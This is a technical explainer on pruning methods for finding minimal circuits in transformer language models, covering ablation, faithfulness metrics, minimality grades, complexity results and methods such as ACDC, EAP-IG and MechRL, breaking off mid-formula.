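# Pruning criteria for finding minimal circuits in neural networks

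## Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, often by finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the explanation of one of its behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They usually find circuits by pruning, which means removing parts of the network for as long as some test still passes and keeping what remains.

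Two teams that prune the same network for the same behaviour but apply different tests can find circuits of different sizes and reach different explanations of how the network works. Here, the target model is the trained network that researchers want to explain, with nothing removed. A component is any unit that pruning can keep or remove.

### A language model as a graph

Most of the evidence about pruning comes from transformer language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

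The model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. Each position in the text then has a running total of vectors, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no computing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

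Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers do the computation. An attention head takes a weighted combination of information from the vectors at earlier positions and adds the result to the vector at the current position. It computes the weights separately for each text. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through a set of neurons, which are units with a simple nonlinear response.

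Before each of these reads, layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by a measure of their spread. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their analysis, on the grounds that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. That scaling still complicates pruning. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so removing one component slightly changes the scale at which later components read all the others.

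This picture can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers, with an edge from one node to another wherever the second reads what the first wrote. Since everything goes through the shared stream, each node has an edge to every node in later layers. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports 158 nodes and roughly 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that has become the field's standard test model. The nodes are its 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers, token input and output logits. There are so many edges partly because each head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions it reads from, and the value determines what it copies.

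Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how finely to divide the network into nodes as a choice the researcher makes before pruning starts. The nodes can be single neurons, or a head can have a separate node for each token position.

### Removing a component

Ablation removes some or all of a component's contribution to a running network, either by scaling it down or by overwriting it with a replacement value. The component's output can't simply be deleted, because later components still take a vector from it as input. Three replacement values are in common use.

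Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object that zero is an arbitrary value. For example, if one entry of a head's output stays close to 5 on every text, later components may depend on it as a constant. Setting it to 0 will then disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Wang and colleagues also found zero ablation noisy in practice.

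They preferred mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts and keeps what is constant. If a head writes a different name on each prompt, its mean output no longer represents any particular name, but it may still indicate that a name belongs in that position.

The last option uses a corrupted prompt, which is much like the original but with the crucial detail changed. Conmy and colleagues discuss the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. A corrupted version starts the war in 1501, so that hardly any ending is too early. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activations (the numbers that each component produces), then runs the original prompt, replacing the activations of the components to be removed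 with the stored ones. This is also called activation patching or resample ablation. One argument for it is that the network really does produce the stored values, whereas an average of many outputs may resemble none of them. Conmy and colleagues credit that argument to Chan and colleagues (2022), but say they prefer this method because more interpretability projects had used it. The choice among the three options can change a circuit's score considerably.

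Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) distinguish between ablating nodes and ablating edges in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one component receives. Edge ablation is therefore more precise, but it takes more compute.

### Circuits and output faithfulness

Ablation makes it possible to run a circuit as if it were a network of its own. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's graph and associates each subgraph with a function, which is computed by feeding in a prompt, holding everything outside the subgraph at its replacement values, and reading off the output. Circuit size is the number of components in the subgraph, and it means little unless the kind of component is specified. When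 Conmy and colleagues automatically pruned GPT-2 small for the task about the war, they kept 68 of its 32,000 edges, which is a very different quantity from 68 heads.

Output faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the target model's output when everything else is ablated. Researchers usually score it in one of two ways.

The logit difference suits tasks with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. It is the logit of the right token minus the logit of the wrong one, and the circuit's score is its logit difference as a percentage of the target model's. A score of 100% means that the differences match, a higher score means that the circuit's difference is larger, and a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong token the higher logit. The weakness of this score is that it depends on only two tokens. If the model gives the right and wrong tokens logits of 10 and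 6, and the circuit gives them 3 and −1, the circuit scores 100% even if an irrelevant token now has a higher logit than either.

KL divergence compares the two whole distributions over next tokens. If the target model gives token t the probability P(t) and the circuit gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the circuit splits it 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51, using natural logarithms. Researchers average this over many prompts. Khadka also rescales it as 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut, so that a perfect match scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0. Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence measures changes to every token's probability, but this makes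 it stricter than the task requires, since the circuit must also match the model's probabilities for tokens irrelevant to the task.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

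One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit does roughly this. At the second "John", one group of heads writes a signal that this token has occurred before. Another group moves the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the final group, the Name Mover Heads, attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then read mostly from "Mary" and copy it to the output. Including some supporting groups, the circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

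The circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues count a head only at the token positions where it contributes to the task, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Both figures cover only the attention part of the network, and Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout. This is a limitation, because the model cannot do the task at all when every MLP layer after the first is ablated.

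To score the circuit, they mean-ablated all the other heads, taking the means from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. These sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which name appeared twice. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so later papers describe the circuit as recovering 87% of the model's performance.

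The 87% is a respectable score, but it is an average over prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts vary very widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues did not base their case on the 87%, since they searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and model behave differently, and found some.

Wang and colleagues made two discoveries that bear directly on pruning. When they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which normally do little of the copying, had made up for the loss, and the researchers named these Backup Name Mover Heads. They also found Negative Name Mover Heads, which push the model away from the right answer, so ablating them makes the model more confident in that answer. It is unclear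 why a network would contain Negative Name Mover Heads, but Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads hedge against confident mistakes.

### Two toy models

Redundancy and opposition are hard to study in a network with 32,000 edges, but two very small models show them in isolation. Each model has two parts, a and b, and one output, y. Ablating a part sets it to zero.

In the redundant pair, y = max(a, b), with a = b = 1 on the given input. In the cancelling pair, y = 2 + a + b, with a = 3 and b = −3.

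| | Redundant pair: y = max(a, b) | Cancelling pair: y = 2 + a + b |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts present | 1 | 2 |
| Only a removed | 1 | −1 |
| Only b removed | 1 | 5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 2 |

The redundant pair keeps its output when it loses either part and fails when it loses both. Wang and colleagues use a similar example, a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and joins them with an OR. Philosophers call such cases, where several causes are each sufficient for the effect, overdetermination. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents overdetermination as the central difficulty for methods that explain networks by intervening on them. Such cases also fit poorly with the common usage of "faithful". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) records that usage, in which a circuit is faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Part a alone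 is sufficient for y = 1, but it is not necessary.

With the cancelling pair, by contrast, removing one part spoils the output, and removing both restores it exactly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) mention in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that real networks could contain two components that push the output in opposite directions, so that they can be removed together but not singly.

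### Reproducing the output and explaining it

People want small circuits because they want to understand them. A person can follow 26 heads in seven groups but not 32,000 edges, and Hadad and colleagues describe it as a common convention that smaller circuits count as more interpretable. The faithfulness test also needs a limit on size, because the complete network reproduces its own output perfectly and explains nothing. But a circuit can reproduce the model's output without computing it the way the model does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting: many algorithms put a list in order, and the ordered list does not reveal which of them ran. A circuit is mechanistically faithful if it computes the output in the way the target model does, and Bushnaq and colleagues regard a good match of outputs as necessary but not sufficient for this. *Are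 We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a 2026 paper, documents cases where, of two circuits of equal size from the same discovery method, the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on held-out prompts.

The cancelling pair illustrates the difference. A circuit that contains neither a nor b outputs 2, as the target model does, but the target model also adds 3 and subtracts 3 to get that result. On another input, where a is still 3 but b is −1, the target model outputs 4 while the circuit still outputs 2.

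## What makes a circuit minimal

A circuit can only be minimal relative to the test it has to pass. Hadad and colleagues write this test as a predicate Φ(C, G), which is true if circuit C is faithful enough to the whole network G. The predicate can be any yes-or-no condition, such as KL divergence below a threshold on a set of prompts, or identical outputs on every possible input. The 26-head circuit for indirect object identification passes a test that requires 85% of the full model's logit difference but fails one that requires 90%.

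Even with a fixed test, "minimal" can have more than one meaning. Removing components one at a time can give a different answer from removing several at once, as with the cancelling pair.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit passes the test and contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
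- A *locally minimal* circuit passes, and removing any single component makes it fail.
- A *subset-minimal* circuit passes, and no smaller circuit inside it passes.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit passes, and no circuit anywhere in the network passes with fewer components.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) introduced quasi-minimality for neural network circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. As long as the empty circuit fails the test, each grade of minimality implies all the weaker ones.

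A tiny network shows how far apart the grades can be. It uses XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so two identical terms cancel. The network takes two bits, x1 and x2, and has six nodes:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Nodes v2 and v3 cancel, v4 and v5 cancel, and v6 adds nothing, so the output is x2. A removed node contributes 0, and a circuit passes the test only if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

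Hadad and colleagues use {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit. It qualifies because it outputs x2, and without v1 the other four nodes cancel to 0. But they mistakenly call v1 its only essential node. Without v2, nothing cancels the x1 from v3, so the output becomes x1 ⊕ x2. Without v4, the output becomes x1. Removing any single node breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal. The full six-node network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because v1 is essential to it and v6 can be removed.

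The circuit {v1, v2, v3} computes x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 = x2. Removing v1 changes the output to 0, and removing v2 or v3 alone changes it to x1 ⊕ x2, so the circuit is locally minimal. The full circuit is not subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which still computes x2.

The circuit {v2, v4} computes x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2. Alone, v2 gives x1 and v4 gives x1 ⊕ x2, and the empty circuit gives 0. None of these outputs x2, so {v2, v4} is subset-minimal. But it is twice the size of {v1}, which outputs x2 directly and is cardinally minimal.

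Six nodes allow 64 circuits, few enough to sort by hand. A circuit with v1 passes if it contains both or neither of v2 and v3, and both or neither of v4 and v5. A circuit without v1 passes if it contains exactly one node from each of those pairs. Eight circuits without v6 pass, and adding v6 to each gives another eight.

| Grade | Circuits that reach it |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 |
| Locally minimal | 8 |
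| Subset-minimal | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 |

All 16 passing circuits are quasi-minimal, so in this network that grade rules out nothing that the test had not already ruled out.

### Three ways to search

Checking every possible circuit in a real model is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 32,000 edges, so the number of possible subsets of edges has more than 9,600 digits. Practical algorithms test a small fraction of these subsets, and Hadad and colleagues determine which grade of minimality each of three such algorithms reaches.

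Greedy search starts from the whole network and goes through the components once in a fixed order, removing each one if the rest still passes the test and keeping it otherwise. It needs n tests for n components and always passes through a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. Conmy and colleagues used an automatic search of this kind to reach 68 edges.

One pass doesn't guarantee local minimality, because a component that was essential early on may become dispensable later. Suppose y = c + max(0, b − a), with c = 2 and a = b = 1, that removing a component sets it to 0, and that the test requires y = 2. The only role of a is to cancel b. If the search tries a first, y rises to 3, so a stays. Removing b then leaves y at 2, so b goes, and c stays because y would otherwise fall to 0. The result is {a, c}, which isn't locally minimal because removing a would now leave y at 2.

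Exhaustive search tests the removal of each component in turn, and repeats this pass until a whole pass removes nothing. At that point, removing any one of the remaining components makes the circuit fail, so the circuit is locally minimal. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, and a search that starts with n components runs n + (n − 1) + … + 1 tests, or about n²/2.

Binary search takes far fewer tests and requires only that the whole network passes and the empty circuit fails. The algorithm puts the components in some order and tests the circuit left after removing the first k of them. Since removing none passes and removing all fails, there must be some k where removing the first k components passes but removing one more fails. The algorithm tests the halfway point, moves to the later half if the circuit passes and to the earlier half if it fails, and repeats until it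 finds such a k. The result is a circuit that passes and contains one component whose removal breaks it. The search doesn't show whether the circuit's other components are necessary.

| Search | Grade | Tests for n components | Tests for 32,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n | About 15 |
| Greedy | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | n | 32,000 |
| Exhaustive | Locally minimal | Up to about n²/2 | Up to about 512 million |

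A higher grade of minimality doesn't always mean a smaller circuit. In the XOR network, greedy and exhaustive search end at {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} in any order, because v6 is the only node that can be removed alone. Binary search in the order v6, v5, v4, v3, v2, v1 first tries removing v6, v5 and v4 together, which passes. Removing v3 as well fails, so it returns {v1, v2, v3} after two tests. In the opposite order, it returns all six nodes. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments on a small image classifier, binary search was the quickest but found larger circuits than greedy search.

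A locally minimal circuit can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest one if it contains pairs of units that cancel out. Hadad and colleagues construct a network that outputs its input x, which one hidden unit copies directly. They then add m pairs of identical units. In each pair, one unit adds its value to the output and the other subtracts the same value. Removing any single hidden unit changes the output, so exhaustive search keeps all 2m + 1 of them, even though the unit that copies x is enough.

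### Monotonic tests

These failures happen because adding a component to a passing circuit can make it fail. In the XOR network, {v1} passes but {v1, v2} fails. Similarly, the Negative Name Mover Heads in the language model GPT-2 small lower the logit difference, so adding them to a circuit that barely reaches a required score may make it fail.

A test is monotonic if, whenever a circuit passes, every larger circuit that contains it also passes. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, a single greedy pass ends at a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the search returned C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside C also passes. Take a component that is in C but not in C′. When the search tried to remove this component, the test must have failed, or the component would not be in C. But the circuit that remained without it still contained all of C′. Since C′ passes, monotonicity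 implies that this circuit passes too, which is a contradiction.

With a monotonic test, 32,000 evaluations give a stronger guarantee than 512 million with a non-monotonic test. Common tests aren't necessarily monotonic, however. Hadad and colleagues show that a test is monotonic if it requires the circuit to match the model for every value that the removed components could take, including mixtures of values from different inputs. Putting a component back then only narrows the range of values, so it can't introduce a new failure. Such a test takes much more computation than one that uses a single replacement value.

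A subset-minimal circuit is not necessarily the smallest one. For example, let y = max(p, min(q, r)), where p, q and r are all 1, and require y = 1. A circuit passes if it contains p, or both q and r, and adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. A greedy search that tries to remove p first succeeds, and then has to keep q and r. A search that leaves p until last finds {p}. Both circuits are subset-minimal, but {q, r} is twice the size of {p}.

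### Blocking sets

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of components that include at least one component from every passing circuit. If the test is monotonic, these are exactly the sets whose removal from the full network makes it fail. In the example with p, q and r, the blocking sets are {p, q}, {p, r} and {p, q, r}.

Every passing circuit includes at least one component from every blocking set. A circuit that missed one would lie entirely within the components left after removing that set, and those components fail. Conversely, any set that includes a component from every blocking set passes, because otherwise the components outside it would form a blocking set that it misses. The smallest passing circuit is therefore the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set, called a minimum hitting set. In this example, it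 is {p}.

Hadad and colleagues use this duality in an algorithm that removes each component, then each pair, then each triple, and records which removals break the network. After each round, it computes a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far and tests it. If that set passes, it is a cardinally minimal circuit. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit, since every such circuit must hit those blocking sets. In the example, no single removal breaks the network, but removing {p, q} or {p, r} does, so the search finds {p} in the second round.

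A lower bound on circuit size is useful because it shows how much larger a greedy circuit could be than the smallest one. But the method is only practical when the blocking sets that matter are small and the network has few components. Hadad and colleagues stopped at triples of neurons in a 31-neuron classifier, which has 4,495 such triples, whereas GPT-2 small has about 5 trillion triples of edges.

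### Which searches are intractable

Adolfi and colleagues prove limits on what any algorithm for finding minimal circuits can do. They study multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as components and zero ablation, and count a circuit as sufficient if it gives the same output as the model. They treat matching on one given input separately from matching on every possible input.

| Problem | One given input | Every possible input |
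|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Check that removing up to k neurons from a given set never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

Solutions to an NP-complete problem can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but no known algorithm finds them that quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such algorithm exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. For these problems, even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because the check must cover every possible input. In coNP problems, "no" answers are the easy ones to check. One harmful removal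 proves that the answer is no, but proving a yes requires covering every combination of removals. #P problems involve counting the solutions to an NP problem.

The proof for a single input relies on the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to one another. The proof builds a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each point, one for each line between points, and one output neuron. A line's neuron fires only if the neurons for both of its endpoints fire, and the output neuron fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 line neurons fire. A circuit that keeps only k point neurons and k(k − 1)/2 line neurons can work only if every pair of the k points is connected. For k = 3, eight neurons are enough only if the graph contains a triangle. A fast general method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques fast, and nobody knows how to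 do that. The network has only four layers, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks.

The smallest sufficient circuit is also hard to approximate. Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, and schemes that come within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that are allowed occasional errors or delays.

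These worst-case results show that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but a trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility in principle but think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that Conmy and colleagues' greedy method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. In their view, this explains why the method sometimes gives interesting results but can also return circuits with many unnecessary parts. The explanation is plausible, though the proofs don't establish it for any particular language model.

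Researchers can translate NP-complete problems into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. Adolfi and colleagues suggest trying this to get around the difficulty of finding circuits for a single input. The translation is not available for circuits that must work on every input.

### Many circuits can pass the same test

Even a perfect search can find more than one minimal circuit. The redundant pair y = max(a, b) has two smallest circuits, {a} and {b}, and the test does not favour either. In the XOR network, the five subset-minimal circuits include two different explanations of the output, one that copies x2 directly and one that combines x1 with x1 ⊕ x2.

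Méloux and colleagues (2025) found this kind of ambiguity in toy networks at every stage of the explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found multiple circuits with zero error in the same network, multiple interpretations of the same circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the network's internal causes and effects. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

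Méloux and colleagues left open whether larger models show the same ambiguity as toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that they do in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers varied the inputs in a controlled way, the discovery algorithm returned circuits with different structures. These circuits were interchangeable, and their apparent specialisation for different inputs came from the algorithm picking different members of a group of equivalent circuits.

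*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives conditions under which a transformer must have several such circuits. Suppose that two sets of edges overlap little but make nearly the same total contribution to the output, differing by at most δ in any logit, and that the right answer always leads by a margin γ. If δ is less than γ/2, both sets give the right answer, because each logit can shift by at most δ, so the lead can shrink by at most 2δ, which is less than γ. The theorem relies on a linear approximation of the network, and it assumes the redundancy rather than proving that trained models have it. The Pythia results are better evidence that they do.

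This ambiguity makes circuits harder to interpret, even when it makes them easier to find. If a pruning method returns {v2, v4}, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the network computes x2 by combining two other signals, and would have no reason to suspect that {v1} is an alternative. Counting the alternatives is intractable in general, so the researcher usually can't find out how many there are. A published "minimal circuit" is therefore often one of several that would pass the same test, and researchers have rarely shown that it is the smallest.

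## Pruning by the effect of removing each part

A greedy search needs a rule for deciding which components to remove. The simplest is to remove a component, measure how much the output changes, and restore the component if the change exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues used roughly this method by hand to study indirect object identification, starting at the logits and tracing back one step at a time. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the procedure as ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Most of the faster methods that followed estimate the same change in output with less computation.

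### ACDC step by step

The researcher supplies a graph of the model, prompts that show the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works backwards through the graph:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. The current circuit is the whole graph.
2. Visit the nodes from output to input, beginning with the logits.
3. At each node, go through the incoming edges one at a time, those from the latest layers first.
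4. Cut the edge provisionally, so that the receiving node gets the stored corrupted value. Run the model and compute the KL divergence between the target model's output and the circuit's.
5. If this cut raised the divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.30. Cutting one edge raises it by 0.02 to 0.32, which is less than τ allows, so the edge is removed. Cutting the next edge raises it by 0.09 to 0.41, so that edge is kept.

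The threshold τ limits the damage from each cut but not the total. A thousand cuts that each add 0.01 to the divergence would all pass a threshold above 0.01, and together they would add 10. A researcher therefore can't predict the final faithfulness from τ and has to try several values. On a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Conmy and colleagues kept 258 of 1,377 edges at τ = 0.005, with a divergence of 0.33. At τ = 0.095 they kept 34 edges, with a divergence of 1.2.

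ACDC works backwards from the output, which saves some tests. Once it has cut every edge out of a head, nothing that enters the head can reach the output, so the head's incoming edges need no testing. Testing each remaining edge takes one forward pass, or one run of the model on the prompts. The indirect object run took 8 minutes on a single GPU, using a coarse graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. On the 32,000-edge graph of GPT-2 small, Khadka counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour. Larger models need much more computation, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes and each pass also takes more.

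At a threshold of τ = 0.0575, ACDC's circuit for indirect object identification contained nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, but no Negative Name Mover Heads. Those appeared at a much lower threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included several previously undocumented heads. When Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by logit difference instead of KL divergence, the negative heads did not appear at any threshold, because removing them raises the logit difference and ACDC's rule keeps only edges whose removal lowers it.

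### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces thousands of runs with one calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and the resulting method is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

Let L be a score such as the logit difference. Let e_clean be the vector that an edge carries on the original prompt and e_corr the vector it carries on the corrupted one. EAP estimates the change in L from corrupting the edge as

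(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

where the gradient ∂L/∂e gives the rate at which L changes with each entry of the vector, measured on the original prompt. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the edge carries (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −3), the estimate is (−2)(0.5) + (0)(−3) = −1. The score is very sensitive to the second entry, but that entry doesn't change, so it contributes nothing.

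The method takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to produce gradients, which gives the gradient for every edge. The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects and keeps the top k. The method does not test the effect of removing all the other edges together.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC by how well they recovered hand-found circuits on three tasks. EAP did best on two, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third. EAP's success is surprising because its estimates on the documentation task explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that hand-found circuits can contain mistakes, which makes agreement with them an unreliable standard. They suggest running EAP first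 and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which beat EAP alone on the documentation task.

### Flat gradients

A gradient describes the score only near the point where it is measured. Suppose an edge carries a single number z and the score is L = min(z, 1), which is flat once z passes 1. On the original prompt z is 3, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Corrupting the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at z = 3 is 0, so EAP estimates the effect as 0.

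The KL divergence between the target model and itself is 0, its lowest possible value, so its gradient at the original prompt is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use task-specific scores instead.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired part of this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring which input tokens matter. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and original prompts. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

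(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂z_v, summed over k = 1, …, m.

Here z′_u and z_u are u's outputs on the corrupted and original prompts, z′ and z are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and m is the number of blends. The derivative is with respect to the input of v.

In the example with min(z, 1), five blends put z at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other points, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is short of the true effect of −1, but the edge no longer looks useless, and more blends bring the estimate closer to −1. In a real network, EAP-IG blends the whole prompt and so changes every component at once. Its average gradient is therefore not exactly what one would get by changing a single edge and leaving the rest alone.

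Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. They compared EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching, which measures the true effect of one edge at a time, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. The gap was widest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. But on indirect object identification, scored by logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while activation patching's circuits quickly passed 0.8.

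EAP-IG was better than EAP at picking out the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its estimates of the true effects were not consistently more accurate.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These comparisons used different tasks and circuit sizes, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit track tests circuits in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, on indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

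Each method supplies circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit the benchmark computes

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the whole model and ∅ the empty circuit. An f of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the model. A circuit can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

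Mueller and colleagues then plot f against circuit size and compute two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it favours methods that find components that help the task. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. If leaving out negative heads lifts f to 1.5, the CPR improves and the CMD gets worse. CMD is therefore better for explaining what the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

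The table shows some of the scores for indirect object identification. The CPR figures come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, for which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reran the benchmark as a competition.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| True effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
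| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |

EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. EAP stayed competitive, and on the hardest science questions its CMD was slightly better than EAP-IG's, 0.18 against 0.22. The ranking does not include ACDC. The closest method, which measures each edge's true effect, scored best on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because the method was so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, and because the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

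Neither score is very informative about very small circuits, because both give every percentage point of circuit size equal weight. If random circuits recover nothing until they contain half the edges, and then improve in a straight line, their CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is what random edges score on GPT-2 small. By the same arithmetic, a method that needs 1% of the edges to match the model and a method that needs 5% differ by only about 0.03. In GPT-2 small, those circuits have 320 and 1,600 edges, a large difference for someone trying to understand the circuit.

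In the 2025 competition, averaging the edge scores of several methods gave the best CPR scores, including 2.43 on GPT-2 small. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the prompts. Its CMD scores were as good as EAP-IG's or slightly better on most tasks, but much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama (0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG).

### MechRL: learning how to prune

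ACDC and EAP-IG start from scratch for every new behaviour. Khadka's *MechRL* (2026) instead trains one policy, a small neural network that picks the next cut, and reuses it. The twelve training behaviours are four variants each of indirect object identification, the greater-than task about the dates of a war, and documentation completion.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first narrows GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges to the 3,000 with the highest scores. The policy then cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at a time, or every edge out of one component, until it stops. After each cut the model runs once to measure faithfulness f, here the rescaled KL divergence that is 1 for a perfect match. The reward for a cut is the resulting change in

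w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f),

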